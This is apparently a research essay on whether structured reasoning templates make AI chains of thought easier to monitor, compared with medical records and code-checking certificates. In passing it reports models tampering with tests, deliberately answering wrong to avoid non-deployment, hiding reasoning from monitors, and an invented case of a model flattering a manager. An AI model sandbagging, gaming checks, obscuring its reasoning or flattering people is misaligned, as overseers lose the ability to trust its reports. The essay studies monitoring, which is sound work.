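# Whether mandated reasoning templates make model thought easier to monitor

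## Reasoning templates, monitoring and the comparison with medical notes

A reasoning template is a fixed set of sections or fields that a language model must fill in as it reasons or reports its reasoning. A developer might require the model to state the task, list its evidence and check its result before concluding. Reviewers might find mistakes and misconduct more easily than in free prose because they know where each item belongs. But the model might fill the template with stock text, from which reviewers would learn little about how it reached its answer. Clinicians have faced the same trade-off for decades because they write their notes under standard headings. Researchers have studied how complete those notes are, what clinicians copy into them and how well reviewers find the errors.

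### What a chain of thought shows, and to whom

Leading language models usually write at some length before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. At first, users got this text by asking a model to think step by step, which improved its answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring results.

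Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the main argument for reading this text. Such training normally scores the final answer and doesn't directly reward or punish the reasoning, so the chain of thought can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models that misbehave have often written phrases like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning.

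Part of the argument rests on the design of the transformer, which is behind nearly all leading models. For each word or word-part a transformer writes, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and it can get from the top back to the bottom only as text. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, some of it has to appear in the text. On easier tasks the model could skip the writing, so a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning, which is a less reliable basis for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

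A monitor is a person or a model that reads another model's reasoning or actions to find errors or misbehaviour. Models now do most of this reading. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use them to watch other models during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal system that watches all tool-using work by its Astra models and pages people who can stop a job. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists plain mistakes as well as unauthorised actions among the things to monitor for. The most important case in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) is a chain of thought that contains an error but still reaches the correct answer, because checking the answer would never expose the error.

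OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests, some faster than expected. If free-form reasoning is becoming less informative, a format that got the model to reveal more would be very useful.

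Korbak and colleagues, however, list training a chain of thought to follow a certain style among the practices that might weaken its connection to the model's decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026) to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. Both warnings concern training. A template in the prompt does not reward the model for form, but a developer who wants the model to follow it reliably may well end up training for that.

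### Monitorability, faithfulness and completeness

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor. A model that reasons openly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French. Guan and colleagues built three kinds of test around this definition.

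An intervention test changes something in the prompt and checks whether the monitor can detect the effect. The simplest version adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for instance that a Stanford professor favours answer D. The researchers run the question many times with and without the hint, and the monitor judges from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the choice. However, the model might have chosen D anyway. Suppose that without the hint it guesses among four options, picking D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, which gives D 85% of the time. The hint has raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers. Because nobody can tell which D answers the hint caused, a monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least that share of them.

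A process test uses problems with few known solution methods. In one, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts identified three methods, each using particular results from relativity. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.

In an outcome-property test, the output is enough to establish what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes every check, the model must have tampered with the checks, and the monitor should be able to find evidence of that decision.

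The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged. Flagging everything scores zero, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. Process tests count only the first share, because a model that gets the physics wrong may still have used the right theorem, which leaves no reliable negative cases. Templates could inflate this score. Given a field for "theorems used", a model could list every plausible theorem and appear more monitorable without showing which one it used. Guan and colleagues wrote some negative examples by hand to check that their monitor was not too lenient, but anyone who scores templated reasoning this way would need to repeat the check on templated text.

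Two of their results are relevant to templates, even before anyone has tested one. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, so a template that damaged the chain of thought would deprive monitors of some of their best evidence. Longer chains were also generally easier to monitor, so terse fields might lose some of that benefit. Padding would probably not provide it. When the researchers rewarded a model for obscure reasoning, monitorability kept falling after the length had levelled off, and some chains came to consist of a filler word such as "Weasel".

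Faithfulness is a different property, the degree to which the written reasoning matches what determined the answer. Completeness is the share of required items that a record contains, whether or not they are true. One of the published samples shows how much the three can differ. A model that had learned it would not be deployed if it showed dangerous knowledge wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Those words are enough for a monitor, even though they leave out most of how the model worked out which answer was right and would fill almost none of the fields in a sensible template.

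Sources disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Guan and colleagues hold that a monitor can do its job without it, provided the text reliably indicates the behaviour in question. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat it as one of several linked conditions: the reasoning must exist and be necessary for hard tasks, be readable, be faithful, allow a monitor to catch harm, and add information beyond what actions alone show. Guan and colleagues seem to be right about catching misconduct in free text, where even a partial admission is useful. Templates strengthen the case for Davies and Bearman's view, because a template makes the model write items it might never have written unprompted. A reviewer who takes those items as the grounds of the decision is relying on faithfulness, whether or not they realise it.

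### Kinds of template and where they apply

The loosest templates have headings in a fixed order, such as problem, approach, check and conclusion, with free prose under each. Stricter ones divide each step into labelled fields, such as a claim, the rule behind it and the result. Others require a quotation, line number or test result as evidence for each claim. This evidence gives the reader something to look up outside the model's own account, which headings and step labels alone do not.

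*Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (2026) includes instructions for a model that reviews another model's solution, and they prescribe a template only for the verdict. The reviewer first explains its analysis in ordinary language. It then fills in three fields: whether it found an error, the number of the faulty step, and one sentence on which stage is unreliable.

Which text the template governs therefore matters at least as much as the wording of its fields. The template can govern the chain of thought itself, which constrains the model's working memory. How well this works depends on controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought. The template can instead govern the visible answer and leave the reasoning before it unconstrained, in which case the fields are part of the text that training rewards for looking good. It can also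 govern a report that the model writes after finishing the work.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises follow-up experiments that offer some early evidence on reports of that last kind. Researchers let models finish and then asked them questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors improved when they could read the new chain of thought this produced, but improved less when they saw only the model's reply. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they used open questions rather than forms. Still, a reviewer who receives only a completed report is in much the same position as the monitors that saw only the reply.

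### The same reasoning in two forms

The following case is invented. A clinic needs a backup generator that can supply 40 kW for ten hours. Generator A supplies 45 kW and holds 120 litres of fuel. Generator B supplies 42 kW and holds 165 litres. The data sheets show that both burn 15 litres an hour, so A would run for eight hours and B for eleven. The clinic's manager mentions that she likes the look of A. A model reasons freely:

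> The manager already sounds set on A, so A is probably the answer to give. Power is fine, at 45 against 40. At roughly 12 litres an hour, 120 litres of fuel will last ten hours, which is just enough. B would work too, but there's no point arguing, so I'll recommend A.

With four fixed fields, the same reasoning might come out like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | 40 kW for 10 hours |
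| Evidence | Generator A supplies 45 kW, holds 120 litres and burns 12 litres an hour |
| Check | 45 kW exceeds 40 kW; 120 ÷ 12 = 10 hours |
| Conclusion | Generator A meets the requirement. Recommend A. |

The template makes the factual error easier to find because the fuel figure is listed with the evidence. A reviewer or a simple program can compare it with the data sheet and see that the model wrote 12 instead of 15. In the free version, the same figure appears mid-sentence after the word "roughly".

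But the form omits the manager's preference, because it had no field for it, and it also omits generator B. It suggests that the requirement led to the check and the check to the recommendation, when the model had settled on A before it checked anything. A reviewer would correct the arithmetic and might never learn that the model tends to agree with whoever is asking. In an intervention test on the manager's remark, a monitor would succeed with the free text and probably fail with the form.

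Better fields would recover some of the missing information. A field for alternatives would have restored B and perhaps the longer running time. A field for "other influences on this choice" is less promising, since the model could complete it by writing "none". The example also favors the free version because that version happens to be candid, and plenty of free reasoning would leave out the manager too. A reviewer with both texts would still have all the information in the free version.

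### The medical note as a comparison

Many medical notes, which are clinicians' written records of patient encounters, follow four headings that the American physician Lawrence Weed promoted from the 1960s. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "objective" covers the examination and test results, "assessment" gives the clinician's judgement of what is wrong, and "plan" sets out what happens next. This layout is reasonably similar to the generator form because the first two sections hold mostly evidence and the third holds the inference.

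Electronic records changed how these sections get filled. Templated text is text that the software inserts automatically, such as a drug list or a standard description of a normal examination. Copy-forward means carrying text from an earlier note into a new one. Both save time but can fill a section with text that nobody thought about. The closest equivalent in a model's reasoning is boilerplate, stock text that fills a section and would read much the same whatever the case.

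| Medical case | Model case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's thinking | The computation that produces the answer | Some of the model's computation runs through the text it writes |
| The finished note | The completed template | A note most resembles a report written afterwards |
| Templated text and copy-forward | Boilerplate, and text repeated from the prompt or earlier steps | Clinicians copy to save time; a model has no such motive |
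| A colleague or auditor who reads the record | The monitor | The monitor is often a model too |
| The patient | Source documents, test results and repeated runs | These may confirm an answer and leave the reasoning unchecked |

The comparison is weakest when someone wants to know what really drove a decision. A colleague who doubts a medical note can question the person who wrote it and examine the patient again. Researchers can also question a model, as the follow-up experiments show, but its answer is open to the same doubts as its original reasoning, and many tasks have no equivalent of a patient to re-examine.

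Researchers can test a model in ways they cannot test a doctor. They can give it the same case a hundred times, with and without a misleading remark, without it retaining anything from earlier attempts. They can also edit the reasoning midway and see whether the answer changes. Developers can alter the model itself, but training it to follow a template may also change how the text relates to the computation behind it. Medical research is therefore a better guide to what people put into templates and what reviewers get out of them than to whether a completed template is a true account.

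Whether a template helps a reviewer depends on whether it adds required items that records would otherwise lack, whether it adds filler, whether the completed form shows the computation that produced the answer, and whether the reviewer catches more errors. A good result on one of these questions does not settle the others. Answering the last requires measuring localisation accuracy and the false-alarm rate as well as the number of errors found. Localisation accuracy is the share of flawed records in which the reviewer identifies the step that contains the error. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound records in which the reviewer reports an error.

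## Whether templates make medical notes more complete and more accurate

A required field helps because a blank line is easier to notice than a missing sentence. Schaad, Berezowska and colleagues (2023) give an example from the University of Bern in *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports*. A pathologist had described a colon cancer in prose, covering the type of tumour, its size, how far it had grown and whether it had entered the lymph vessels. The researchers rewrote the description as a synoptic report, a list that gives each required item its own line. One line stayed empty because the pathologist had never mentioned whether the tumour had visibly perforated the bowel. Someone reading the prose can't tell whether the pathologist looked and found no perforation or didn't look, but anyone filling in the list would have seen the empty line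 before signing.

The Bern team measured completeness as the share of applicable items on a standard checklist that were present. They scored 200 synoptic reports on lung and colon cancer and 200 narrative reports from just before the change. Baranov, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2019), in *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports*, applied a stricter rule to Dutch national data, counting a report as complete only if it contained every required item. This rule produces much lower figures for reports of the same quality. If a report has ten required items and the writer independently remembers each one 95% of the time, only about 60% of reports will be complete.

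| Reports | Measure | Narrative | Synoptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer (Schaad and colleagues) | Share of items present | 67% | 96% |
| Colon cancer (Schaad and colleagues) | Share of items present | 93% | 97% |
| Oesophageal cancer (Baranov and colleagues) | Share of reports with every item | 65.7% of 685 | 97.9% of 806 |
| Stomach cancer (Baranov and colleagues) | Share of reports with every item | 42.5% of 463 | 95.6% of 505 |

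The gain for colon cancer was small because Bern's pathologists had already been dictating those reports from an older template. The items on it appeared in more than 90% of the narrative reports, and most of the improvement came from three items it had left out. Writers seem to report what their template lists. Only "additional pathologic findings", an optional line for anything else, became less common in the new format. A note on the template asked for relevant findings only, which may have discouraged pathologists from using that line.

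In the Dutch data, nearly every narrative report already included the tumour's depth and the lymph node count, both essential for staging. The template mostly added items such as size, grade and location. Narrative reports were also improving without it. For oesophageal cancer, the share of narrative reports that were complete rose from 48.7% in 2012–13 to 65.7% in the later period, when some pathologists had switched to the template and others had not. Baranov and colleagues mention national audits and the concentration of surgery in fewer hospitals as possible reasons.

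Surgeons' reports show a similar pattern. A 2026 review, *Implementation of Synoptic Reports in Enhancing Documentation Practices in Pediatric Surgical Oncology*, combines two comparisons covering 235 reports on children's cancer operations. Surgeons recorded whether the tumour had spilled in 48.6% of narrative reports and 92.7% of synoptic ones. A template field is especially useful here because a surgeon who saw no spillage has little reason to mention it in prose.

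### What a completeness score can miss

A recent trial found a striking improvement in the completeness of notes, but its design almost guaranteed that result. *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking* (Roemer, Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2026) randomised 43 patients at increased risk of inflammatory rheumatic disease, including people with psoriasis or back pain. Before their appointments, 22 answered an online questionnaire, and software turned their answers into a summary that the doctor could copy into the note. The other 21 received usual care. A reviewer who did not know which patients were in which group then checked each final note against a list of screening items. The median score was 100% with the summary and 46.9% without it. In orthopaedics, the control notes scored 10%.

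The questionnaire and the reviewer's checklist contained the same items, and all 22 notes in the summary group included the summary, largely word for word. The score therefore measures whether the text was present, and doctors would get 100% whether or not they had read it. Roemer and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They add that the control doctors may have asked about things they never wrote down, and they leave the accuracy of the notes and doctors' review of the summaries to future studies. The pasted text could still be useful. One of the five orthopaedic patients in the summary group reported every listed sign of axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and the clinic sent the summary with the referral to a rheumatologist.

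Ebbers, Kool and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality*, asked clinicians to judge the quality of notes as well as their coverage. They drew 288 notes from two Dutch head and neck cancer centres, half from before the centres adopted structured forms and half from after. Clinicians at each centre rated the other centre's notes, and the average score rose from 64.4 to 77.2 out of 100. The largest gain was for allergies and adverse drug reactions, from 25.6 to 84.7. The score for the assessment section, which records the clinician's judgement, rose from 74.5 to 85.9, and the score for the plan of care did not improve significantly. These results fit the idea that forms mainly serve as reminders to include standard facts, although the judgement sections also started with higher scores and had less room to improve.

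The structured notes were about 45% longer for first visits and 53% longer for follow-ups, but the raters found them more concise, which is decent evidence against padding. However, the raters could tell from the layout which notes were structured, and the scoring instrument covered qualities such as clarity, order and completeness, but not whether the content was true. They had not seen the patients either, so a wrong allergy entry could have scored as well as a correct one. Ebbers and colleagues also cite a small trial, with a sample of 36, in which a redesigned template produced better organised notes than a traditional one, but the notes were less accurate and less useful.

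### Whether a prompt helps a radiologist find more

Radiology allows a better test of accuracy, because a second reader can look at the same scan. *Reporting frequency of radiology findings increases after introducing visual rating scales* compared 111 brain scan reports from before a template was introduced with 125 from after. The patients were being tested for cognitive impairment, and the template asked radiologists to rate features such as shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The share of reports that mentioned this region's shrinkage rose from 29% to 76%. The share of patients with the shrinkage whose reports identified it (the true-positive rate) rose from 10% to 55%. Some radiologists may have noticed the shrinkage before but not thought it worth mentioning, but either way, a doctor who relied on the report was better informed with the template. Only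 29% of the later reports covered all the requested features.

Readers can also leave out findings that a template prompts them to report, even when they fill it in. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a pilot study of newly diagnosed brain tumours, the structured reports included far more of the expected items than the free-text ones. Yet the expert who filled them in left out a second tumour, an aneurysm and a small stroke, even though the form covered tumours, blood vessels and the scan signal that reveals a recent stroke. The free-text reports also gave a clearer picture of the tumour's texture, which had no field of its own on the form.

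Gormly, Brown and Agarwal (2024) audited 134 cancer scan reports from an Australian database of radiology discrepancies in *Errors in oncology CT*. In 96% of cases the radiologist had missed something, often at a site where cancer typically spreads. Radiologists had used a cancer template for 92 of the 134 reports, and the audit found no significant link between templates and errors. This is weak evidence, since a database of known discrepancies can't show how many errors the templates prevented, but it does show that radiologists still missed many findings when they used a template.

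### Recorded care and observed care

An entry such as "lungs clear" implies that the doctor listened to the patient's chest, and an observer in the room can check whether that happened. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), trained observers followed nine emergency medicine residents through 180 patient encounters. The residents thought the study was about how they used their time. Three more residents took part but withdrew their data after learning the real purpose.

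The first comparison concerned the review of systems, in which a doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 body systems. The notes listed a median of 14 systems, while the audio recordings supported a median of five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of all listed systems. Much of the excess came from a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers treated as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 entries that implied a visible act.

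Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region were unsupported, compared with 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations. The residents apparently examined what mattered for the complaint and recorded much of the rest without examining it. They also had a reason to write long notes, because US payment rules had tied reimbursement to documentation since the 1990s.

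The observers may have missed quick manoeuvres or conversations that took place when they were absent, but the rules for counting symptoms favoured the doctors in cases of doubt. A more important limitation is that Berdahl and colleagues had no comparison group writing without templates and couldn't separate automatically inserted text from typed text. Their results show that completed fields can be badly wrong, but not how much the fields contributed to the errors.

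In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared notes with transcripts of 49 recorded visits to US Veterans Affairs clinics, and also checked for omissions. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Only 31% fully covered the medical issues that patients had raised. For psychosocial issues, such as trouble affording food, the figure was 45% when the patient raised them and 92% when the clinician did. The reviewers still gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, so notes can be rated fairly accurate overall even when many of their statements can't be verified.

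Those clinicians knew about the cameras, but the 2024 paper also summarises a 2020 study in which Saul Weiner's team secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians by actors posing as patients. The notes left out 455 findings and falsely recorded 181, or roughly four omissions and two false entries per visit. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues consider templates a likely cause of unverifiable content in their own sample but, like Berdahl and colleagues, did not test this by comparing notes written with and without templates.

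A required field can also be filled in and still give almost no information. At one New York hospital, emergency staff could not admit a patient electronically until they had filled in a field for employment status. Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningless Use*, compared the staff's entries for 100 patients with what registration clerks had recorded. The staff had chosen "N/A" for 92 patients and "retired" for the other eight, so the field was 100% complete, but only seven entries matched the clerks' records. When the researchers asked why, nearly all the staff said that the information was irrelevant to the patient's care.

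### When authorities require a surgical checklist

Operating teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist stop at set points to confirm details aloud. A study published in 2009 linked the checklist to a fall in hospital deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, and thousands of hospitals adopted it. In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

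Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted checklists, covering more than 200,000 procedures, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible. The Ontario data are not consistent with the reduction of around 43% that an earlier review had calculated from three smaller studies.

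The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario results, doubts such reports. Direct observation elsewhere gives good reason to share his doubt. PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012) summarises research by Levy and colleagues at a children's hospital, where staff often failed to carry out individual checklist items.

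*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%. Teams carried out the first two stages of the checklist in every operation and the last in 80%, so the records were mostly right that a checklist had taken place but much less reliable about what the team had covered.

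Paper forms can also fail by being left incomplete. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found a mandatory checklist in 93% of patients' charts, but only 22% had every item checked. An auditor can see an empty box on the form, but it took a camera in the operating room to find boxes ticked for steps that nobody performed.

Defenders of the checklist argue that poor implementation explains the weak results. Levy and colleagues blamed it for the lapses they observed, and Urbach and colleagues accept it as a possible explanation for their own results. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory, and where the odds of death fell only for those patients. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because those operations may have differed from the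 others in ways that affect survival. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, provides better evidence that implementation can change. It describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. The hospital had staff adapt the checklist to local needs, clarified what each item meant and standardised who did what.

The defenders are probably right that a checklist can't help much if teams carry out only half of it. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some special intervention or educational programme, and the province's approach was consistent with the World Health Organization's advice. If that counts as poor implementation, poor implementation is a likely result of a mandate. The argument is therefore a better defence of the checklist as a practice than of compulsory reporting. Testing it also requires independent observation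 of what teams did, since otherwise any disappointing result could be taken as proof of poor implementation.

### Measuring completeness and accuracy separately

The evidence on completeness is strong enough to guide the design of a reasoning template. A developer who adds a field for assumptions can expect a model to write something about them far more consistently than it would in free prose. The choice of fields matters a great deal, because writers may neglect whatever the template omits. Extra fields may also introduce errors. With the employment question and the ear examinations, people carelessly or falsely filled in items that had little to do with the case.

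There is much less evidence about accuracy, and most of the studies that compared records with observed care did not compare templates with free text. The brain-scan study gives some reason for optimism about items that a writer would otherwise overlook. But a template can add true information and still make a record less reliable. Suppose free-text notes cover 50 of 100 relevant items, and 48 of those entries are correct. A template fills in all 100, and 75 are correct. The notes are now twice as complete and have 27 more correct entries, but the share of false entries has risen from 4% to 25%.

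A completeness score would show only that templates made notes more complete. To find the false entries, researchers had to compare notes with recordings or with what observers saw. Similarly, an independent log of a model's actions can be used to check its report that it ran a test or opened a file, but there is no such log for checking its explanation of why it chose one answer over another.

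## Templates that make a model cite evidence for each claim

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) describe a template they built at Meta and tested on programming tasks. It requires a model to support each claim with evidence from the code. They call the completed template a semi-formal certificate because the model writes in ordinary language but must structure its argument like a proof.

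In their main task, the model receives two patches (small changes to a program's code) for the same bug and decides whether the project's tests would give the same results with either one. It works as an agent, searching the project and opening files over repeated steps, but it can't run the project's code or tests. The researchers know the right answer because they can run them. Under the standard prompt, the model explains its thinking in any format and answers yes or no.

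### The certificate field by field

The certificate opens with definitions from the prompt. Two patches count as equivalent if every existing test gives the same result with both, so a difference that no test exercises doesn't matter. In the premises that follow, the model states what each patch changes, in which file, and what the tests check.

The longest part covers the tests. For each test that the fix is supposed to make pass, the model writes one claim per patch, predicting whether the test will pass and tracing the code path that leads to that result. It then marks the two outcomes as the same or different. It does the same for tests that already passed, if the patches could affect them differently. If the model thinks the patches differ, it must name a test with different outcomes as a counterexample, and if it thinks they are equivalent, it must explain why no counterexample exists.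 Finally, the model reaches its conclusion by applying the definition to the predicted outcomes.

Ugare and Chandra's main example is a pair of patches to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Both change a function that writes years as two digits and gave wrong results for years before 1000. The first patch uses `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which appears to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two. The second takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. Both seem to give 76 for the year 476, and under the standard prompt the model classified the patches as equivalent.

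The model had assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, but the same file defines its own `format` at line 340, and Python uses a file's own functions before its built-in ones. This function takes a date and interprets the "d" in "04d" as the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so the program crashes. With the certificate, the model looked up the definition, followed the call to the crash and named the test for early years as its counterexample.

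The published template for this task has no field for function definitions, but the published answer has a heading for them, so the prompt that produced the answer may have been more specific than the published one.

### Results on three tasks

| Task | Model | Standard prompt | Certificate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 hard pairs of patches | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10 → 28 |
| 200 patches compared with a correct fix | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 20 → 38 |
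| 200 patches compared with a correct fix | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 21 → 43 |
| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11 → 20 |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 18 → 25 |
| Finding the faulty code for 90 bugs | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | Not given |
| Finding the faulty code for 90 bugs | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | Not given |

The researchers chose the 170 pairs to be difficult, and many contained patches that looked alike but gave different test results. The 200 patches were a random sample from one coding agent, and half were correct. Two other models graded the answers to the code questions against experts' marking schemes. In the fault-finding task, the model received a failing test and had five guesses to cover every faulty region.

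Sonnet's results on the last two tasks don't support Ugare and Chandra's description of the improvement as consistent. In their text, Sonnet's score on the code questions under the standard prompt is 85.3%, which would turn its tiny gain into a tiny loss. They suggest that the benefit may level off when a model is already strong. That fits the code questions, where Sonnet did better than Opus under the standard prompt, but not the fault-finding task, where Sonnet was clearly weaker and still gained nothing.

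The reported percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 that differed. With the certificate, Opus got 93 of the equivalent pairs right, up from 78, and 58 of the differing pairs, up from 55. Most of the headline improvement therefore came from reporting fewer differences that didn't affect the tests. The certificate would help someone who mainly worries about accepting a faulty patch much less than the Django example suggests.

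### Whether the form or the extra work helped

On the hard pairs, the certificate nearly tripled the number of steps. The model might have done as well if told to read more code. Ugare and Chandra can't rule this out because they didn't test a condition with equal effort and no template.

Some of their other results suggest that extra steps don't fully explain the improvement. On the 200 patches, Opus scored 86.0% in a single call, without exploring the project. Letting it explore for about 20 steps under the standard prompt raised this only to 87.0%, while the certificate raised it to 93.0%. In a smaller fault-finding test, the model received all the relevant code at once and did no exploring. The certificate still raised its score from 55.6% to 63.9%, but this is a difference of only about three bugs, and filling in the form presumably made the model write more. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated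 Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that length alone helps. When models had to fill in missing parts of proofs about programs, those that reasoned at length often began with a sensible plan and then drifted away from it.

The certificate probably helps by directing the extra work to the relevant code. If so, a one-line instruction to read the definition of every function the answer relies on might produce much of the same gain, and this would be easy to test.

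Ugare and Chandra scored only final answers, which is the bigger gap for a monitor. Checking each reasoning step would have required experts, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They also say they designed certificates to be easier to check by hand than the full log of an agent's steps. Certificates are plausibly easier to check because they are shorter and more orderly, but the researchers didn't test this with readers.

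### Certificates that were incomplete or wrong

The paper's error analysis shows agents skipping cases and making unsupported claims, although the paper states that an agent filling in a certificate can do neither. Some agents assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. Others guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names when the source code wasn't available. Others noticed a real difference between two patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. The template was only part of a prompt, and the paper describes no program that would reject a certificate with a missing trace. A model can fill in the result of a check without doing it, like the medical residents who recorded examinations that observers never saw.

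A thorough certificate can also mislead. In one case, the model had to decide whether a program needed its check for an empty build directory. It traced five functions, found a real way for the directory to be empty, and confidently concluded that the check was necessary. The check was redundant because code that runs later already handles the problem. The model made this mistake even though the template included a section on what evidence would exist if the opposite answer were true. A reader who looked up all five functions would probably have found nothing wrong, because the certificate left out the later code.

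### Checkable fields and prose fields

The checkable fields in a certificate point to something outside the model's account that a person or program can look up, run or recompute. Prose fields require more trust because they contain only an explanation, and the reader has to judge whether it is convincing.

| Certificate field | Entry in the Django case | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
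| Premise | The first patch calls `format` | Read the patch |
| Predicted outcome | The test for early years fails with the first patch | Run the test |
| Trace | The `format` at line 340 expects a date | Open the file at that line |
| Counterexample | The test for early years gives different outcomes | Run that test with both patches |
| Reason that no counterexample exists | Not needed here | Run every relevant test, or judge the argument |
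| Conclusion | The patches are not equivalent | Compare the predicted outcomes |

A verdict that two patches differ is therefore easier to check than a verdict that they are equivalent. A single test can confirm a difference, but a claim of equivalence covers every relevant test, and the certificate supports it with a general reason in prose. Of the 19 hard pairs that Opus still got wrong with the certificate, it called 12 equivalent when they weren't.

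A citation can also be accurate without supporting the claim. A program can easily confirm that line 340 defines a function called `format`, but confirming that the function crashes when it receives 476 takes a test or some understanding of the code. Confirming that the model has cited everything relevant is even harder, as the build-directory case shows.

### Making fields readable by a program

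*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) converts a model's written reasoning into steps that a program can partly check. Each step has a type and lists the facts or earlier steps it relies on. A "compute" step contains a formula and its claimed result, which the program recalculates. An "assume" step introduces a premise from the problem. A "deduce" step names a rule of inference, such as "if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C", and a "conclude" step gives the answer. The program also checks that no step relies on a later one and that the reasoning obeys any limits expressible as formulas, such as squares a robot must not enter. A second model judges the deductions and anything else the program can't evaluate. If a check fails, the original model gets a report identifying the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

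Using the format with a cycle of checking and retrying raised one Qwen reasoning model's scores from 83.3% to 90.0% on 30 competition maths problems and from 60.3% to 89.3% on planning a robot's route. On working out family relationships from stories, the score rose from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a simpler method, in which the model drafts questions to check its own answer, reached 70.3%. The program handled about 81% of the checks on compute steps in the maths problems, but under 3% in the family stories. When the researchers replaced the program's checks with a model's judgement, the maths score fell to 83.3%, a difference of two problems. These results don't show what the format would achieve without the checking and retrying.

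Recalculation doesn't catch wrong inputs. In the generator example from the opening section, a program would accept 120 ÷ 12 = 10, because the arithmetic is right and only the fuel rate is wrong. As *Grading the Graders* (2026) puts it, recomputation "certifies the computation rather than the answer". VeryTrace offers some protection, because a separate model extracts the facts from the problem before it receives the reasoning. Given the data sheet, that model could record the correct rate of 15 litres an hour.

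*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) supports this kind of separation with a similar argument that a code review can't detect a mistake in the patch's interpretation of a bug if the review starts from the same interpretation. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, extracting the facts separately helped with maths and planning but slightly lowered the score on family relationships.

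On a separate set of solutions to school maths problems, the checker still accepted 9.7% of the flawed ones and had a false-alarm rate of 11.4%.

### Extracting formal claims from prose

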